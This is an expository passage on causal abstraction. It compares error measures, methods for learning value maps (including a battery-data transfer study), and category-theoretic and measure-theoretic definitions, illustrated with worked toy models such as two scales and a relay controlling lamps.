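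The two approaches give different errors for total cholesterol. In the earlier model, the two combinations with a total of 1 have disease risks of 0.9 and 0.1, and with equal weights the high-level model gives 0.5. Rischel and Weichwald's measure averages the low-level results first, which also gives 0.5, so the error for do(total=1) is zero. Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes before averaging. In every noise state, one combination causes the disease and the other doesn't, so the high-level outcome is wrong for one of them. If d is 1 for a wrong outcome and 0 for a correct one, the average distance is 0.5 for any noise map.

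Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when the low-level interventions that correspond to a high-level one have very different effects. Their formula doesn't ensure this, as the cholesterol example shows. Zero error means only that the model is right on average for the stated mix.

They also differ over who chooses the distance. Beckers and colleagues leave d to the user, since one researcher may care about errors in height and another about errors in gender. Rischel and Weichwald object that the modeller must then judge the importance of high-level variables they have only just invented. They add that if a model's purpose is already clear, one can directly evaluate the decisions it leads to. But using the Jensen-Shannon distance is also a choice about which errors matter. It treats outcomes as labels, so predicting 21 degrees when the truth is 20 counts as much as predicting 90. This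 is reasonable when the outcomes are cancer and no cancer, but less so for temperatures.

Letting the user choose d makes errors harder to combine. Beckers and colleagues prove that an exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error e has a total error of at most e. If the approximation comes first, the bound is k·e, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the differences between the two low-level models. A physicist modelling an ideal gas approximates first, by assuming frictionless collisions between particles, and then abstracts, by summarising their energies as a temperature.

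Not every approximate abstraction splits into these steps. When each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables, there is always an altered low-level model that the high-level model summarises exactly, so the approximation can come first. Beckers and colleagues give an example where no altered high-level model summarises the original low-level model exactly.

### Learning the value maps

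All these calculations assume that the value maps are already known. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) considers two laboratories that know their own models and agree on which variables correspond, but don't know which values correspond. The task is to find the value maps with the smallest worst-case error.

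The interventions can't be treated separately because they share value maps. The effects of smoking on tar and on cancer both involve the map for smoking, so a change that improves one comparison may worsen the other. Trying every combination of maps works only for small models. Even a model with four levels of smoking reduced to three, three levels of tar reduced to two, and two values of cancer has 36·6·2 = 432 combinations.

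The joint method therefore lets the matrix entries take any value between 0 and 1 and optimises all the maps together by gradient descent. A temperature setting pushes the entries back towards 0 or 1. The loss also includes a penalty for high-level values that no low-level value maps to, because the method could otherwise reduce the error by mapping everything to one value.

Zennaro and colleagues tested the method on four models of lung cancer, which were small enough that they could find the best maps by trying them all. Two of the models had no exact solution. They compared the method with two alternatives. One solved each intervention separately and combined the results, and the other solved them in random order and froze each map once it was learned. They measured distance from the best maps as the sum of the absolute differences between matrix entries, so each wrongly mapped value normally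 adds 2.

| Method | Distance from the best maps | Jensen-Shannon error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3.25 ± 2.06 | 0.50 ± 0.31 | 3.74 |
| One after another | 1.45 ± 1.55 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 7.10 |
| Joint | 0.85 ± 0.64 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 8.12 |

The joint method came closest on average but took longer to run. It had a slightly lower error than the sequential method and was better by a larger margin at finding the right maps. A low error doesn't guarantee the right maps, because different maps can fit the same distributions almost equally well. On the model with the most variables, which includes genetic factors, coughing and fatigue, the joint method's average distance from the right maps was 3.00, or about one and a half wrong values out of eight. Without the penalty for unreached values, the distance rose to 5.00 even though the error fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

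The method can also give some interventions more weight. Putting 80 per cent of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer reduced that error from 0.28 to 0.25. The standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.05, so this is weak evidence that weighting helps.

### Battery data from two laboratories

Zennaro and colleagues then applied the method to coating electrodes for lithium-ion batteries. A machine spreads a wet coating through an adjustable gap, and the width of the gap affects the mass loading, which is the amount of dry material on each square centimetre. Mass loading determines the battery's energy density. Experiments are expensive, so pooling data from different laboratories could save money.

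The high-level model was based on 64 samples from the French laboratory LRCS, taken at three gap widths. The low-level model was based on 239 samples from the Warwick Manufacturing Group (WMG), taken at six gap widths, with mass loading measured at two locations. The researchers divided mass loading into five bins and estimated the matrices from observed frequencies. Even these simple models allow about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations of value maps. The learned map for the gap matched identical widths in the two laboratories and kept the others roughly in order. The map for mass loading was harder to interpret, partly because some pairs of readings at the two locations never occurred, so the data did not determine where the map should send them.

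To see whether the abstraction was useful, the researchers left out the data for one gap width and trained a regression on the rest to predict the mass loading at that width.

| Training data | Test data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LRCS without the chosen width | LRCS at that width | 1.86 ± 1.75 |
| The same, plus all translated WMG data | LRCS at that width | 0.22 ± 0.26 |
| LRCS and translated WMG data, both without the chosen width | LRCS and WMG data at that width | 1.22 ± 0.95 |

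The typical error fell from about 1.4 bins to 0.5 when the WMG data covered the missing width. The improvement was much smaller when they didn't, though that result isn't strictly comparable because its test set also included WMG data.

The best result may be too optimistic. The researchers appear to have learned one abstraction from all the LRCS data before leaving out any width. If so, the map used to translate the WMG data was partly fitted to the test data. Two of the six WMG widths, 75 and 200 micrometres, were also extrapolations from a statistical model rather than measurements. The experiment shows that data can be transferred between laboratories through a learned abstraction, but a fair test of the gain would require relearning the abstraction each time a width is left out.

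### What the matrices leave out

As we saw with the noisy wire, matrices don't determine counterfactuals. Rischel and Weichwald don't consider counterfactuals, so they use matrices. Zennaro and colleagues write that reducing a model to matrices also makes it impossible to compute interventions. That claim is too strong if the noise terms are independent, as they are for the wire. If variables share hidden noise, one has to compute the interventional matrices from the full model first.

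An α-abstraction has no noise map, so zero error means only that the models agree in distribution. Suppose the noisy wire introduced at the beginning flips half of all bits. Its output Y is then 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the input X. A high-level model in which Y is a fair coin unconnected to X has the same matrix, so the abstraction error is zero. But in any single noise state, changing X changes the wire's output and not the coin's, so the models disagree after one of the two interventions do(X=0) and do(X=1).

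With a distance of 1 for a wrong output, the measure of Beckers and colleagues is therefore at least 0.5, however one maps the noise. This contradicts their statement that the distance is zero exactly when the interventional distributions agree. A zero distance does imply that the distributions agree, but they can also agree when the distance is positive.

The same gap appears in the smoking model, where the matrix doesn't determine the probability that a smoker with cancer would have had it if she had never smoked. The matrix gives cancer probabilities of 0.50 for smokers and 0.20 for non-smokers. The probability that she would have had cancer anyway is lowest, at zero, if none of the noise states that cause cancer in smokers would cause it in non-smokers. It is highest, at 0.20/0.50 or 40 per cent, if every noise state that causes cancer in non-smokers also causes it in smokers. Including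 tar doesn't narrow this range, because its matrices don't specify the effects of individual noise states either.

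## A merged chain of variables in category theory: one definition for many kinds of abstraction

The matrix equation for smoking and cancer compares two routes from a low-level variable to a high-level one. Exact transformations, τ-abstractions and abstractions for counterfactual queries all use similar comparisons, but differ in which interventions they cover and how they treat the noise. Two recent papers use category theory, a branch of mathematics about composing processes, to write these comparisons as a single definition. A chain of four variables illustrates the definition.

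### A chain with two possible summaries

Suppose four binary variables form a causal chain, A → B → C → D. A is a fair coin flip, and each later variable copies the one before it with probability 0.9 and flips it otherwise (the numbers are invented). A modeller merges A and B into a high-level variable X, and C and D into Y, so the high-level graph is X → Y. Y takes the value of D, and X could take the value of either A or B.

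If B is 1, D is also 1 when the two remaining links both copy or both flip, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The table shows all four ways of setting A and B.

| Intervention | Probability that D = 1 | X, if X is B | X, if X is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=0, B=0) | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A=0, B=1) | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| do(A=1, B=0) | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| do(A=1, B=1) | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

If X is B, interventions with the same X have the same effect on D. The high-level model can then give Y = 1 a probability of 0.18 when X is 0 and 0.82 when X is 1. If X is A, do(X=1) has to represent one intervention where that probability is 0.18 and another where it is 0.82. Any single number the high-level model gives is off by at least 0.32 for one of them.

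Observational data would not reveal this problem. When nobody intervenes, D is 1 in 75.6 per cent of the runs where A is 1, and a high-level model with that probability reproduces the joint distribution of A and D exactly. The problem does not arise if the modeller leaves B out of the high-level model instead of merging it with A. Then do(X=1) sets only A, B follows from its own mechanism, and 75.6 per cent is the correct probability that D is 1.

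The choice of Y matters less because nothing in the high-level model depends on Y, so Y could be C. If D affected a fifth variable that the high-level model kept, Y would have to record D.

### Arrows, copies and squares

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows can be composed if the first ends where the second begins. In the category needed here, the objects are finite sets of values and the arrows are Markov kernels. Composing two arrows means multiplying their matrices, just as multiplying the matrices for smoking and tar gave the effect of smoking on cancer.

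A Markov category is a category whose arrows behave like Markov kernels. Arrows can run side by side, which for kernels means independently. Every object has an arrow that copies a value and one that discards it. Running an arrow and then discarding its output must be the same as discarding its input, which holds for kernels because each row of a kernel's matrix sums to 1.

Copying makes it possible to define "deterministic" without using probabilities. An arrow is deterministic if copying its output is the same as copying its input and running the arrow on each copy. A fair coin toss is not deterministic, because two copies of one toss always match, while two separate tosses differ half the time. A finite kernel is deterministic exactly when every row of its matrix contains a single 1.

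A string diagram shows variables as wires and mechanisms as boxes. A wire that splits copies its value, and a wire that stops discards it. In the diagram for setting A and B in the chain, the wires for A and B come in at the bottom. A's wire stops immediately. B's wire enters the box for C, whose output splits, with one branch leaving at the top as C and the other passing through the box for D. The diagram shows that A has no further effect once B is set, which is why X can leave out A.

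A functor maps one category to another and preserves composition. For Markov categories, it also preserves copying, discarding and running processes side by side. A causal graph generates its own category, whose arrows are all the symbolic string diagrams built from one type of box per variable. A causal model is a functor from this category that assigns a set of values to each wire and a kernel to each box. These assignments determine the kernel for every larger diagram.

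A natural transformation is a family of maps from one functor to another, with one map for each object. For every arrow, the two routes around a square must give the same result, in which case the square commutes. Write K for the matrix from (A, B) to (C, D), N for the high-level matrix from X to Y, and T_X and T_Y for the matrices of the two summaries. The square for the chain is

K·T_Y = T_X·N

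If X is B, the square commutes. If X is A, no choice of N makes it commute.

### A causal model as a functor

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines an abstraction using a functor from the category of the high-level graph to that of the low-level graph, together with a natural transformation. In the chain, the functor sends X to the pair (A, B), and the box for Y to the diagram that produces C and D from A and B. The natural transformation consists of the summaries, which must be deterministic.

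The functor maps the high-level model to the low-level one because a single high-level mechanism can correspond to a diagram with many low-level boxes. An earlier categorical definition by Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo translated the low-level graph into the high-level one. Englberger and Dhami point out that this makes merging difficult. To merge A, B and C into one variable, the earlier definition would need a map from the value of A alone to a value for all three, and similar maps from B and C.

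The summaries must be deterministic, because the definition would rule out almost nothing if they could be random. If T_X and T_Y ignored their inputs and returned fair coin flips, the square would commute for any low-level model, as long as the high-level Y was also a fair coin flip. Determinism also allows squares to fit together when a variable has several effects. The diagram then copies the variable's value, and summarising before copying must give the same result as copying before summarising.

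Englberger and Dhami's definition lets a modeller form a high-level graph by merging variables, or by deleting a variable and drawing arrows from its causes to its effects. However, the modeller can't delete a variable that directly affects two others. The resulting graph must also have no loops, so in the chain, A and C can't merge while B remains separate.

These rules come from diagrams that use each box at most once. Such diagrams correspond to interventional distributions. For instance, the diagram for the distribution of D after setting B uses the boxes for C and D once each. A diagram that used C's box twice would sample C twice, which never happens in a single run.

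The definition covers the earlier notion of constructive abstraction if the models are deterministic and the noise state is an additional variable. It also covers the part of Xia and Bareinboim's earlier definition that concerns interventions. Englberger and Dhami leave open whether it also covers exact transformations.

Lorenz and Tull write that the definition needs a fix. One gap is that diagrams that use each box at most once don't form a category. For example, one such diagram copies A and produces B from one copy. Another passes that B along and produces B again from the other copy of A. Each uses B's box once, so composing them gives a diagram that uses it twice.

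Englberger and Dhami also argue that their framework provides strong abstractions that are not constructive, contrary to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture. In their examples, concepts correspond to directions in a space rather than separate variables. For instance, the low-level variables could be V1 and V2, and the high-level variables could be V1 + V2 and V1 − V2. This is not a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, because fixing V1, V2 or both never corresponds to fixing only the sum. Lorenz and Tull can include such cases because they allow interventions that change the low-level mechanisms in other ways. The earlier example with a switch and two swapped outputs uses only ordinary interventions, so it still contradicts the conjecture.

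### Reversing the maps

In the original definition, a summary can merge low-level values only if they have the same effects. This requirement resembles the abstract invariance condition, but it compares distributions instead of individual noise states.

Englberger and Dhami also define a version they call effect-focused, which reverses the maps. It maps each high-level value to a probability distribution over low-level values, and summarising a draw from that distribution must return the original high-level value.

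In the chain, the reversed version allows X to be A, so do(X=1) now means setting A to 1 and drawing B from its usual distribution given A = 1. The draw works like Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernel, except that the population determines the weights.

The restriction now falls on Y, whose value must determine the distribution of (C, D) whatever the value of X. This holds if Y is C, because D depends only on C. It fails if Y is D, because among runs where D is 1, C is also 1 in about 98 per cent of cases when A is 1 but in only 66 per cent when A is 0.

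In a more practical example, Englberger and Dhami consider groups of voters who respond similarly to campaign advertisements but may differ in their initial support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one voter has even odds of voting yes, another has odds of 3 to 1, and an advertisement doubles both odds. If exactly one of them votes yes, it is the second voter 75 per cent of the time, with or without the advertisement. The total number of yes votes therefore captures everything the advertisement changes, even though the two voters have different probabilities of voting yes.

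### Mapping questions up or down

Lorenz and Tull define abstraction in terms of queries. A query is a question with inputs and outputs, such as what distribution D has when someone sets B to a given value. A model with queries is a functor that maps each query to a kernel. The definition of abstraction concerns only these kernels, so a modeller can require agreement on many queries or on few.

A downward abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level query. In the chain, setting X corresponds to setting A and B. The values are left open in both cases, so a single square covers all four rows of the table.

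An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones, and queries at both levels usually include specific values. For example, if the high-level variable X is the low-level variable B, both do(A=0, B=1) and do(A=1, B=1) map to do(X=1). The map doesn't have to be defined for every low-level query, but at least one low-level query must map to each high-level query.

Lorenz and Tull prove that filling in the values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one, provided that every high-level value has a low-level counterpart. An upward abstraction can't always be turned into a downward one. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, do(sum=1) corresponds to setting one low-level variable and do(sum=0) to setting two, so no single low-level query matches setting the sum.

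Exact transformations are upward abstractions. Constructive abstractions have both an upward and a downward form, as do counterfactual abstractions, which require agreement on counterfactual queries. Lorenz and Tull consider the downward form more fundamental and suspect that the upward form is prominent mainly because researchers have focused on interventions with specific values. The downward form is shorter to state and shows which variables correspond. But when people can carry out only a few specific interventions on a system, the upward form describes more directly what they can test.

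### Matching each mechanism

Besides agreement on queries, a component-level abstraction requires a match between each component of the high-level model, such as a causal mechanism, and a diagram of low-level components. A square must commute for each high-level component. Replacing every box in a high-level query with its low-level diagram must also produce the diagram for the corresponding low-level query.

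For causal models, Lorenz and Tull call this mechanism-level abstraction and prove that it is equivalent to a constructive abstraction whose groups satisfy a condition on the low-level graph. Each high-level variable has a set containing its group and all the low-level variables that can affect that group without going through the groups of the high-level variable's direct causes. The condition is that no two of these sets overlap. In the chain, the sets are {A, B} for X and {C, D} for Y, so the condition holds.

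Lorenz and Tull give an example of what the condition excludes. One can picture it as a switch that controls a relay, which controls two lamps. The high-level model omits the relay and has an arrow from the switch to each lamp. The relay belongs to the collections of both lamps, so the two collections overlap.

Excluding this model is right if the relay is noisy. Suppose the relay fails to follow the switch in 10 per cent of runs (again an invented figure) and the lamps always follow the relay. The two lamps then always match. In the high-level model, each lamp fails independently in 10 per cent of runs, so the lamps differ in 2·0.9·0.1 = 18 per cent of runs.

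If every mechanism is deterministic, the high-level model is correct after every high-level intervention. The diagrams still differ, because the low-level diagram uses the relay once and the translated high-level diagram uses it twice. Lorenz and Tull therefore add a rule for deterministic models that treats these diagrams as equal. The condition on the groups is also weaker for these models. It requires only that no collection contain a variable from another group.

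The deterministic relay also conflicts with a theorem of Englberger and Dhami. They claim that their definition holds exactly when the interventional distributions of the grouped variables agree. With the relay omitted, all these distributions agree, but their rules don't allow deleting the relay because it affects both lamps. Agreement on interventions therefore isn't enough for the functor to exist with this matching of variables.

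Mechanism-level abstraction can be easier to check. Constructive abstraction requires agreement for every subset of the high-level variables that an intervention might set, which means 1,024 subsets for ten variables. At the mechanism level, it is enough to check ten squares and the condition on the graph. An intervention only removes boxes, and the squares for the remaining boxes still fit together, so the definition doesn't need to mention interventions.

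The 99-voter example satisfies the stronger definition. Lorenz and Tull don't know whether most practical abstractions do, or whether a good abstraction should.

### Three places for the noise

Englberger and Dhami mostly keep the noise inside the arrows. Each mechanism is a kernel, so their squares compare interventional distributions.

Lorenz and Tull can also separate the noise from a kernel by replacing its box with a deterministic box and a noise variable that has its own distribution. This replacement is a component-level abstraction in which the summaries change nothing, and it turns a collection of kernels into an SCM. There are usually many ways to do it.

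Once the noise is explicit, a diagram can copy it. A counterfactual query draws one noise state and feeds it into several altered versions of the same model. For the noisy wire, one such query is the probability that Y would be 1 both after do(X=0) and after do(X=1). This probability is 0 if the noise acts by flipping the bit, because exactly one of the two outputs is 1. For the threshold wire, it is 0.1. Running the kernel twice gives 0.1·0.9 = 0.09, which is wrong for both wires because each run draws new noise.

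The noise can also remain an open input with no distribution. The summaries must then include maps for the noise, and the square compares outcomes in every noise state. Lorenz and Tull treat the background influences on the 99 voters this way.

| Place of the noise | What the square compares | Voltage model and threshold wire |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the kernels | Interventional distributions | Agree |
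| A random state that the diagram copies | Joint distributions of counterfactual outcomes | Disagree |
| An open input | Outcomes in each noise state | Disagree |

When the noise is an input, Lorenz and Tull require each high-level noise variable to have its own group of low-level noise variables. τ-abstraction does not require this, so two high-level noise terms in a linear model, for example, can share some low-level noise. A modeller can avoid the restriction by treating all the noise at each level as a single variable, but the diagram no longer shows which noise affects which mechanism.

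D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, make the noise explicit in a different way. Their functor starts from a category with two objects and an arrow between them, rather than from a causal graph, because they want to learn abstractions when the graph is unknown. The functor maps one object to the probability space of the noise (its possible states and their probabilities) and the other to the probability space of the endogenous variables. It maps the arrow to the mixing function that computes the endogenous variables from the noise.

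A natural transformation between two such functors consists of a noise map and a state map. It requires that

τ(M_L(u)) = M_H(τ_U(u))

for each noise state u, where M_L and M_H are the mixing functions. This is the run-by-run equation for doing nothing. Interventions change the mixing functions and so need squares of their own, which this definition of abstraction doesn't require.

The semantic embedding principle requires the state map to have a right inverse, which is a way to turn every high-level state into a low-level one such that summarising the low-level state returns the original. For finite models, this only requires that at least one low-level state maps to each high-level state. For example, if X is B, one can turn X = 1 into (A, B) = (0, 1) and get 1 back.

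For linear models, D'Acunto and colleagues impose a much stronger condition. The squared weights of each summary must sum to 1, and the weight vectors of different summaries must be orthogonal. This excludes the ordinary average of two variables, since (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, even though the average has a right inverse that maps a mean of 3 to (3, 3). The general principle doesn't imply the stronger condition, but the condition makes the optimisation easier and ensures that embedding high-level states preserves distances.

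D'Acunto and colleagues learn the state map by making the summarised low-level distribution match the high-level one, using only observational data and partial knowledge of which variables correspond. More than one map can produce the same match. For example, if all the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, reversing the sign of every weight in the map gives the same distribution. They acknowledge that a map that produces a perfect match may not be the true abstraction, and interventional consistency is guaranteed only if it is.

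### What the generality buys

Composition takes one line to prove. Suppose a second abstraction simplifies N to N′ using the summaries T′_X and T′_Y, so that N·T′_Y = T′_X·N′. Then

K·T_Y·T′_Y = T_X·N·T′_Y = T_X·T′_X·N′

Composing the two summaries therefore gives an abstraction from the original model to the simplest one. The argument uses only composition, so it covers both interventional and counterfactual queries without a separate proof for each definition.

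This proof covers only exact abstractions. Neither Englberger and Dhami nor Lorenz and Tull provide an error measure, and Lorenz and Tull leave approximate abstraction to future work. Rischel and Weichwald's bound is still needed when the squares commute only approximately. Both papers also assume that the models have no causal loops, so they don't cover every equilibrium model that Rubenstein and colleagues allowed.

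The definition's generality has also helped extend a practical result about the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for deriving causal effects from a graph and observational data. Anand and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a modeller merges variables and applies the rules to the smaller graph, the conclusions are valid for the original one. Englberger and Dhami extend this to graphs from which the modeller has also deleted variables, including graphs with hidden common causes. They prove this for ordinary probability and suggest trying to prove it for other Markov categories.

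A sceptic could object that much of this work only restates known definitions. Lorenz and Tull's proof that exact transformations are upward abstractions, for instance, is that this is immediate from the definitions. The framework also has the weaknesses of the definitions it includes. For example, the unrelated models of the wire and the weather form an upward abstraction under the bit-reversing state map if doing nothing is the only query. Category theory doesn't determine which queries a modeller should include or where to put the noise.

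The objection is fair for the recovered definitions, but mechanism-level abstraction is a new and stronger requirement. It came from asking whether the squares commute for individual mechanisms as well as for whole queries. The relay example shows that two models can agree on every high-level intervention without their mechanisms matching.

The general definition also applies to systems that ordinary causal models can't describe. Quantum states can't be copied, so quantum processes don't form a Markov category, but Lorenz and Tull's definition of abstraction requires only discarding. A classical causal model can therefore be an abstraction of a quantum circuit, with measurements as the summaries. One of their examples is a hypothetical circuit that identifies the weather and type of road in a photograph, then predicts the country where it was taken. They state which squares would have to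 commute. They also warn that forcing a circuit to match a classical model could remove the quantum effects that made the circuit worth using.

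## Two noisy measurements of one quantity: abstraction in measure theory

The categorical definitions of abstraction exclude causal loops and describe a model through finitely many mechanisms. In *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023) start with ordinary probability theory and add only what they need to describe interventions. Their framework, called a causal space, has no structural functions, noise variables or causal graph.

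### One kernel for every set of components

A probability space consists of a set of possible states, a collection of events (sets of states) and a probability distribution P over the events. Measure theory works with events because a single value of a continuous variable, such as a height of exactly 170 cm, usually has probability 0.

In a causal space, each state is a list of values, one for each component of the system. The components serve as endogenous variables, and they are necessary because an intervention must act on something separate. Forcing a die to show 6 makes a 5 impossible, but only because the two outcomes exclude each other.

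P is the observational distribution. For every set S of components, a causal space also has a Markov kernel K_S, which Park and colleagues call a causal kernel. K_S(v, A) is the probability of event A after an intervention that gives the components in S the values they have in state v. The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

- Setting nothing changes nothing. In symbols, K_∅(v, A) = P(A).
- The components in S take exactly the values that the intervention gives them. In symbols, K_S(v, A ∩ B) = 1_A(v)·K_S(v, B) for every event A that concerns only those components and every event B. Here 1_A(v) is 1 if v belongs to A and 0 otherwise.

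An intervention can also draw the values for S from a distribution Q. The result is then the average of the kernel over Q:

P(A after the intervention) = ∫ K_S(v, A) Q(dv)

One of the paper's examples has two components, the altitude and temperature of a random location. Altitude is normal with mean 1,000 metres and variance 300. Fixing it at e metres makes the temperature normal with mean (1200 − e)/20 degrees and variance 1/4. Heating a place doesn't change its altitude, so the kernel for temperature leaves the distribution of altitude unchanged. Observing the temperature does change this distribution. Among locations where it is 11 degrees, one above average, the mean altitude is 985 metres.

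An SCM without loops determines a causal space, which one obtains by computing the distribution after every possible intervention and then discarding the functions and the noise. The flipping wire and the threshold wire therefore become the same causal space. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) draws the same distinction between SCMs, which encode causality in their equations, and causal spaces, which take the kernels as given.

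### Loops, shared causes and continuous time

Taking the kernels as given makes causal loops easy to represent. In the paper's model of a rice market, if the government holds the supply at 3 million tonnes, the price averages 4,500 Korean won per kilogram. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won instead, farmers produce more, and the supply averages 4 million tonnes. Supply and price affect each other. Structural equations for such a loop may have no solution or several, but a causal space directly specifies the distribution that follows each intervention.

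Continuous time causes a different problem for SCMs. Brownian motion describes a particle that random collisions push around. An SCM must specify the direct causes of the particle's position at each moment, but there is always another moment between any two, so no earlier position is a direct cause of a later one. A causal space can describe the motion without specifying direct causes. Setting the position to 0 at time 1 restarts the motion from 0 and doesn't change the earlier path, whereas observing the particle at 0 at time 1 changes what one should believe about that path.

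Park and colleagues also discuss ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise and fall together although neither affects the other. A causal space can represent this with two components. They write that an SCM would have to add a common cause, such as the weather. That is true of the SCMs they consider, which have independent noise terms, but an SCM that allows correlated noise also needs only the two variables.

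The drawback of this freedom is that the axioms barely restrict how the kernels relate to each other. Suppose that do(X=0) always results in Y = 0 and Z = 0. In an SCM without loops, do(X=0, Y=0) would have the same result, since Y is 0 anyway. In a causal space, it can result in Z = 1 instead. This might be right if setting Y has side effects, but it might also be a modelling mistake that the axioms allow. A causal space with ten components also has 1,024 kernels, whereas an SCM with ten variables has ten functions. Park and colleagues don't aim to replace SCMs, which they consider easier to interpret and better at expressing the assumptions behind causal estimates from observational data.

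### Maps between causal spaces

Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, define a causal transformation from one causal space to another. It consists of two maps:

- ρ sends each low-level component to a high-level component.
- κ is a Markov kernel that turns each low-level state into a probability distribution over high-level states. It replaces the state map τ and, unlike τ, can be random.

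Write P′ and K′ for the high-level distribution and kernels, and ρ⁻¹(S) for the low-level components that ρ sends to a set S of high-level components. The two maps must satisfy three conditions:

- Admissibility: the distribution that κ gives to the components in S depends only on the low-level components in ρ⁻¹(S).
- Distributional consistency: drawing a low-level state from P and passing it through κ gives P′.
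- Interventional consistency: for every low-level state v, every event A and every S, the two routes agree.

The last two conditions are, in symbols,

∫ κ(v, A) P(dv) = P′(A)

∫ K_ρ⁻¹(S)(v, dv′)·κ(v′, A) = ∫ κ(v, dw)·K′_S(w, A)

The left side of the second equation describes setting a group of low-level components to their values in v, letting the rest of the system respond and then summarising the result. The right side describes summarising v first and then setting the high-level components in S to the resulting values. In finite models, the integrals are sums and the equation becomes K·κ = κ·K′, which is the commuting square of the Markov category.

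A causal transformation is an abstraction if ρ is surjective, meaning that at least one low-level component maps to each high-level component. Distributional consistency is then the special case of interventional consistency where S is empty. In a perfect abstraction, κ is also an ordinary surjective function f.

ρ assigns every component to a group, so a modeller can't drop one. In the model of smoking, tar and cancer, the modeller can group tar with cancer and define κ so that it doesn't depend on tar. This doesn't work for the relay that controls two lamps. If the relay is grouped with the switch, someone can set the two differently, and the lamps follow the relay. If it is grouped with one lamp, setting that group also changes the other lamp.

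### The average of two scales

Buchholz and colleagues use the following model to illustrate independence after an intervention:

X = N

Y1 = X + U1

Y2 = X + U2

N, U1 and U2 are independent standard normal variables. For example, X could be the difference between a parcel's weight and its nominal weight, and Y1 and Y2 could be the readings of two imprecise scales. Without an intervention, the readings have a correlation of 1/2 because both depend on X. After do(X=x), they are independent because only U1 and U2 still vary.

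Now replace the two readings with their average M. The map ρ keeps X and sends both Y1 and Y2 to M, and κ is the function f(x, y1, y2) = (x, (y1 + y2)/2). This is admissible, because M depends only on the readings. Substituting the equations gives

M = X + (U1 + U2)/2

The natural high-level model is therefore M = X + W, where W is independent of X and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2.

To check distributional consistency, we compare the models without an intervention. In both, X has variance 1, M has variance 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and their covariance is 1. The variables are jointly normal with mean 0, so these numbers determine their joint distribution, and the models agree.

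Interventional consistency requires a comparison for each set of high-level components:

| High-level intervention | Low-level counterpart | Result at both levels |
|---|---|---|
| do(X=x) | do(X=x) | M is normal with mean x and variance 1/2 |
| do(M=m) | do(Y1=y1, Y2=y2), where the average of y1 and y2 is m | X is standard normal |
| do(X=x, M=m) | Setting all three components | X = x and M = m |

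The average is a perfect abstraction because it doesn't matter which two readings produce it. Tampering with the scales doesn't change the parcel, so X stays the same whether we set the readings to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 2.

Linear summaries like these work even when the noise is not normal, provided that the high-level noise has the distribution of the corresponding sum. Buchholz and colleagues write, about a similar example of their own, that it is crucial for all the distributions to be normal, but normality just makes the check easier, because comparing variances and covariances is then enough.

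### A printer that reads one scale

Suppose a printer reads only the first scale and prints a weight Z = Y1 + V on the label, where V is another independent standard normal variable. The high-level model keeps X, M and Z.

Y1 differs from M by (U1 − U2)/2, which has variance 1/2 and is independent of both X and M. The high-level equation Z = M + V′, where V′ is normal with variance 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, therefore reproduces the observational joint distribution of X, M and Z exactly. It also gives the correct distribution after do(X=x).

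The abstraction fails when someone sets the readings. The interventions do(Y1=1, Y2=3) and do(Y1=3, Y2=1) both correspond to do(M=2), but Z is normal with mean 1 after the first and mean 3 after the second, with variance 1 in both cases. No high-level kernel can match both distributions. The averages in the linear model failed in the same way. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.68, so any high-level kernel must be at least 0.34 away from one of them.

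The average is the problem, not the idea of a summary. If M recorded Y1 and ignored Y2, all the conditions would hold again.

### A summary with noise of its own

The scales example also illustrates a random κ. In the model without the printer, a clerk now copies the average by hand and makes an error E, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The high-level model keeps X and the clerk's number, C. This κ is random because the low-level state doesn't contain E.

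The conditions still hold. After do(X=x), C is normal with mean x and variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the high-level equation can produce exactly this distribution. Setting the scales to 1 and 3 now corresponds to drawing C at random from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/2. X stays standard normal on both routes.

But a noisy summary causes trouble if the quantity it measures has effects. Suppose the printer uses the true average, so Z = (Y1 + Y2)/2 + V, and the high-level model keeps X, C and Z. Whatever the clerk writes, the mean of Z is 2 if someone holds the scales at 1 and 3, and 4 if someone holds them at 3 and 5. The clerk could write 3 in either case, but the high-level kernel for do(C=3) can't give Z both means.

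Buchholz and colleagues use random maps mainly for inclusions, which place a small model inside a larger one. For example, a model with only X and Y1 fits into the model with both scales if κ keeps X and Y1 and draws Y2 from its distribution given the other two. This inclusion is not an abstraction, because no component of the smaller model maps to Y2. They prove that the same construction works for any SCM without loops, even if the missing variables include hidden common causes. Interventional consistency then applies only to the components that both models contain.

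### Comparison with exact transformations

Buchholz and colleagues list three advantages of their definition over exact transformations. The state map can be random. The map between components determines which interventions correspond, so a separate intervention map is unnecessary. The definition covers inclusions as well as abstractions. Where both definitions apply, they agree. For instance, the two-variable model of the parcel is also an exact transformation of the model with two scales if the allowed interventions are those in the table.

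They also stress that they consider all possible interventions instead of a chosen list. This is true of the high-level model, but at the low level interventional consistency tests only interventions on whole groups, so do(Y1=3) alone has no high-level counterpart. An exact transformation can have the same restriction, but its list of allowed interventions makes it explicit.

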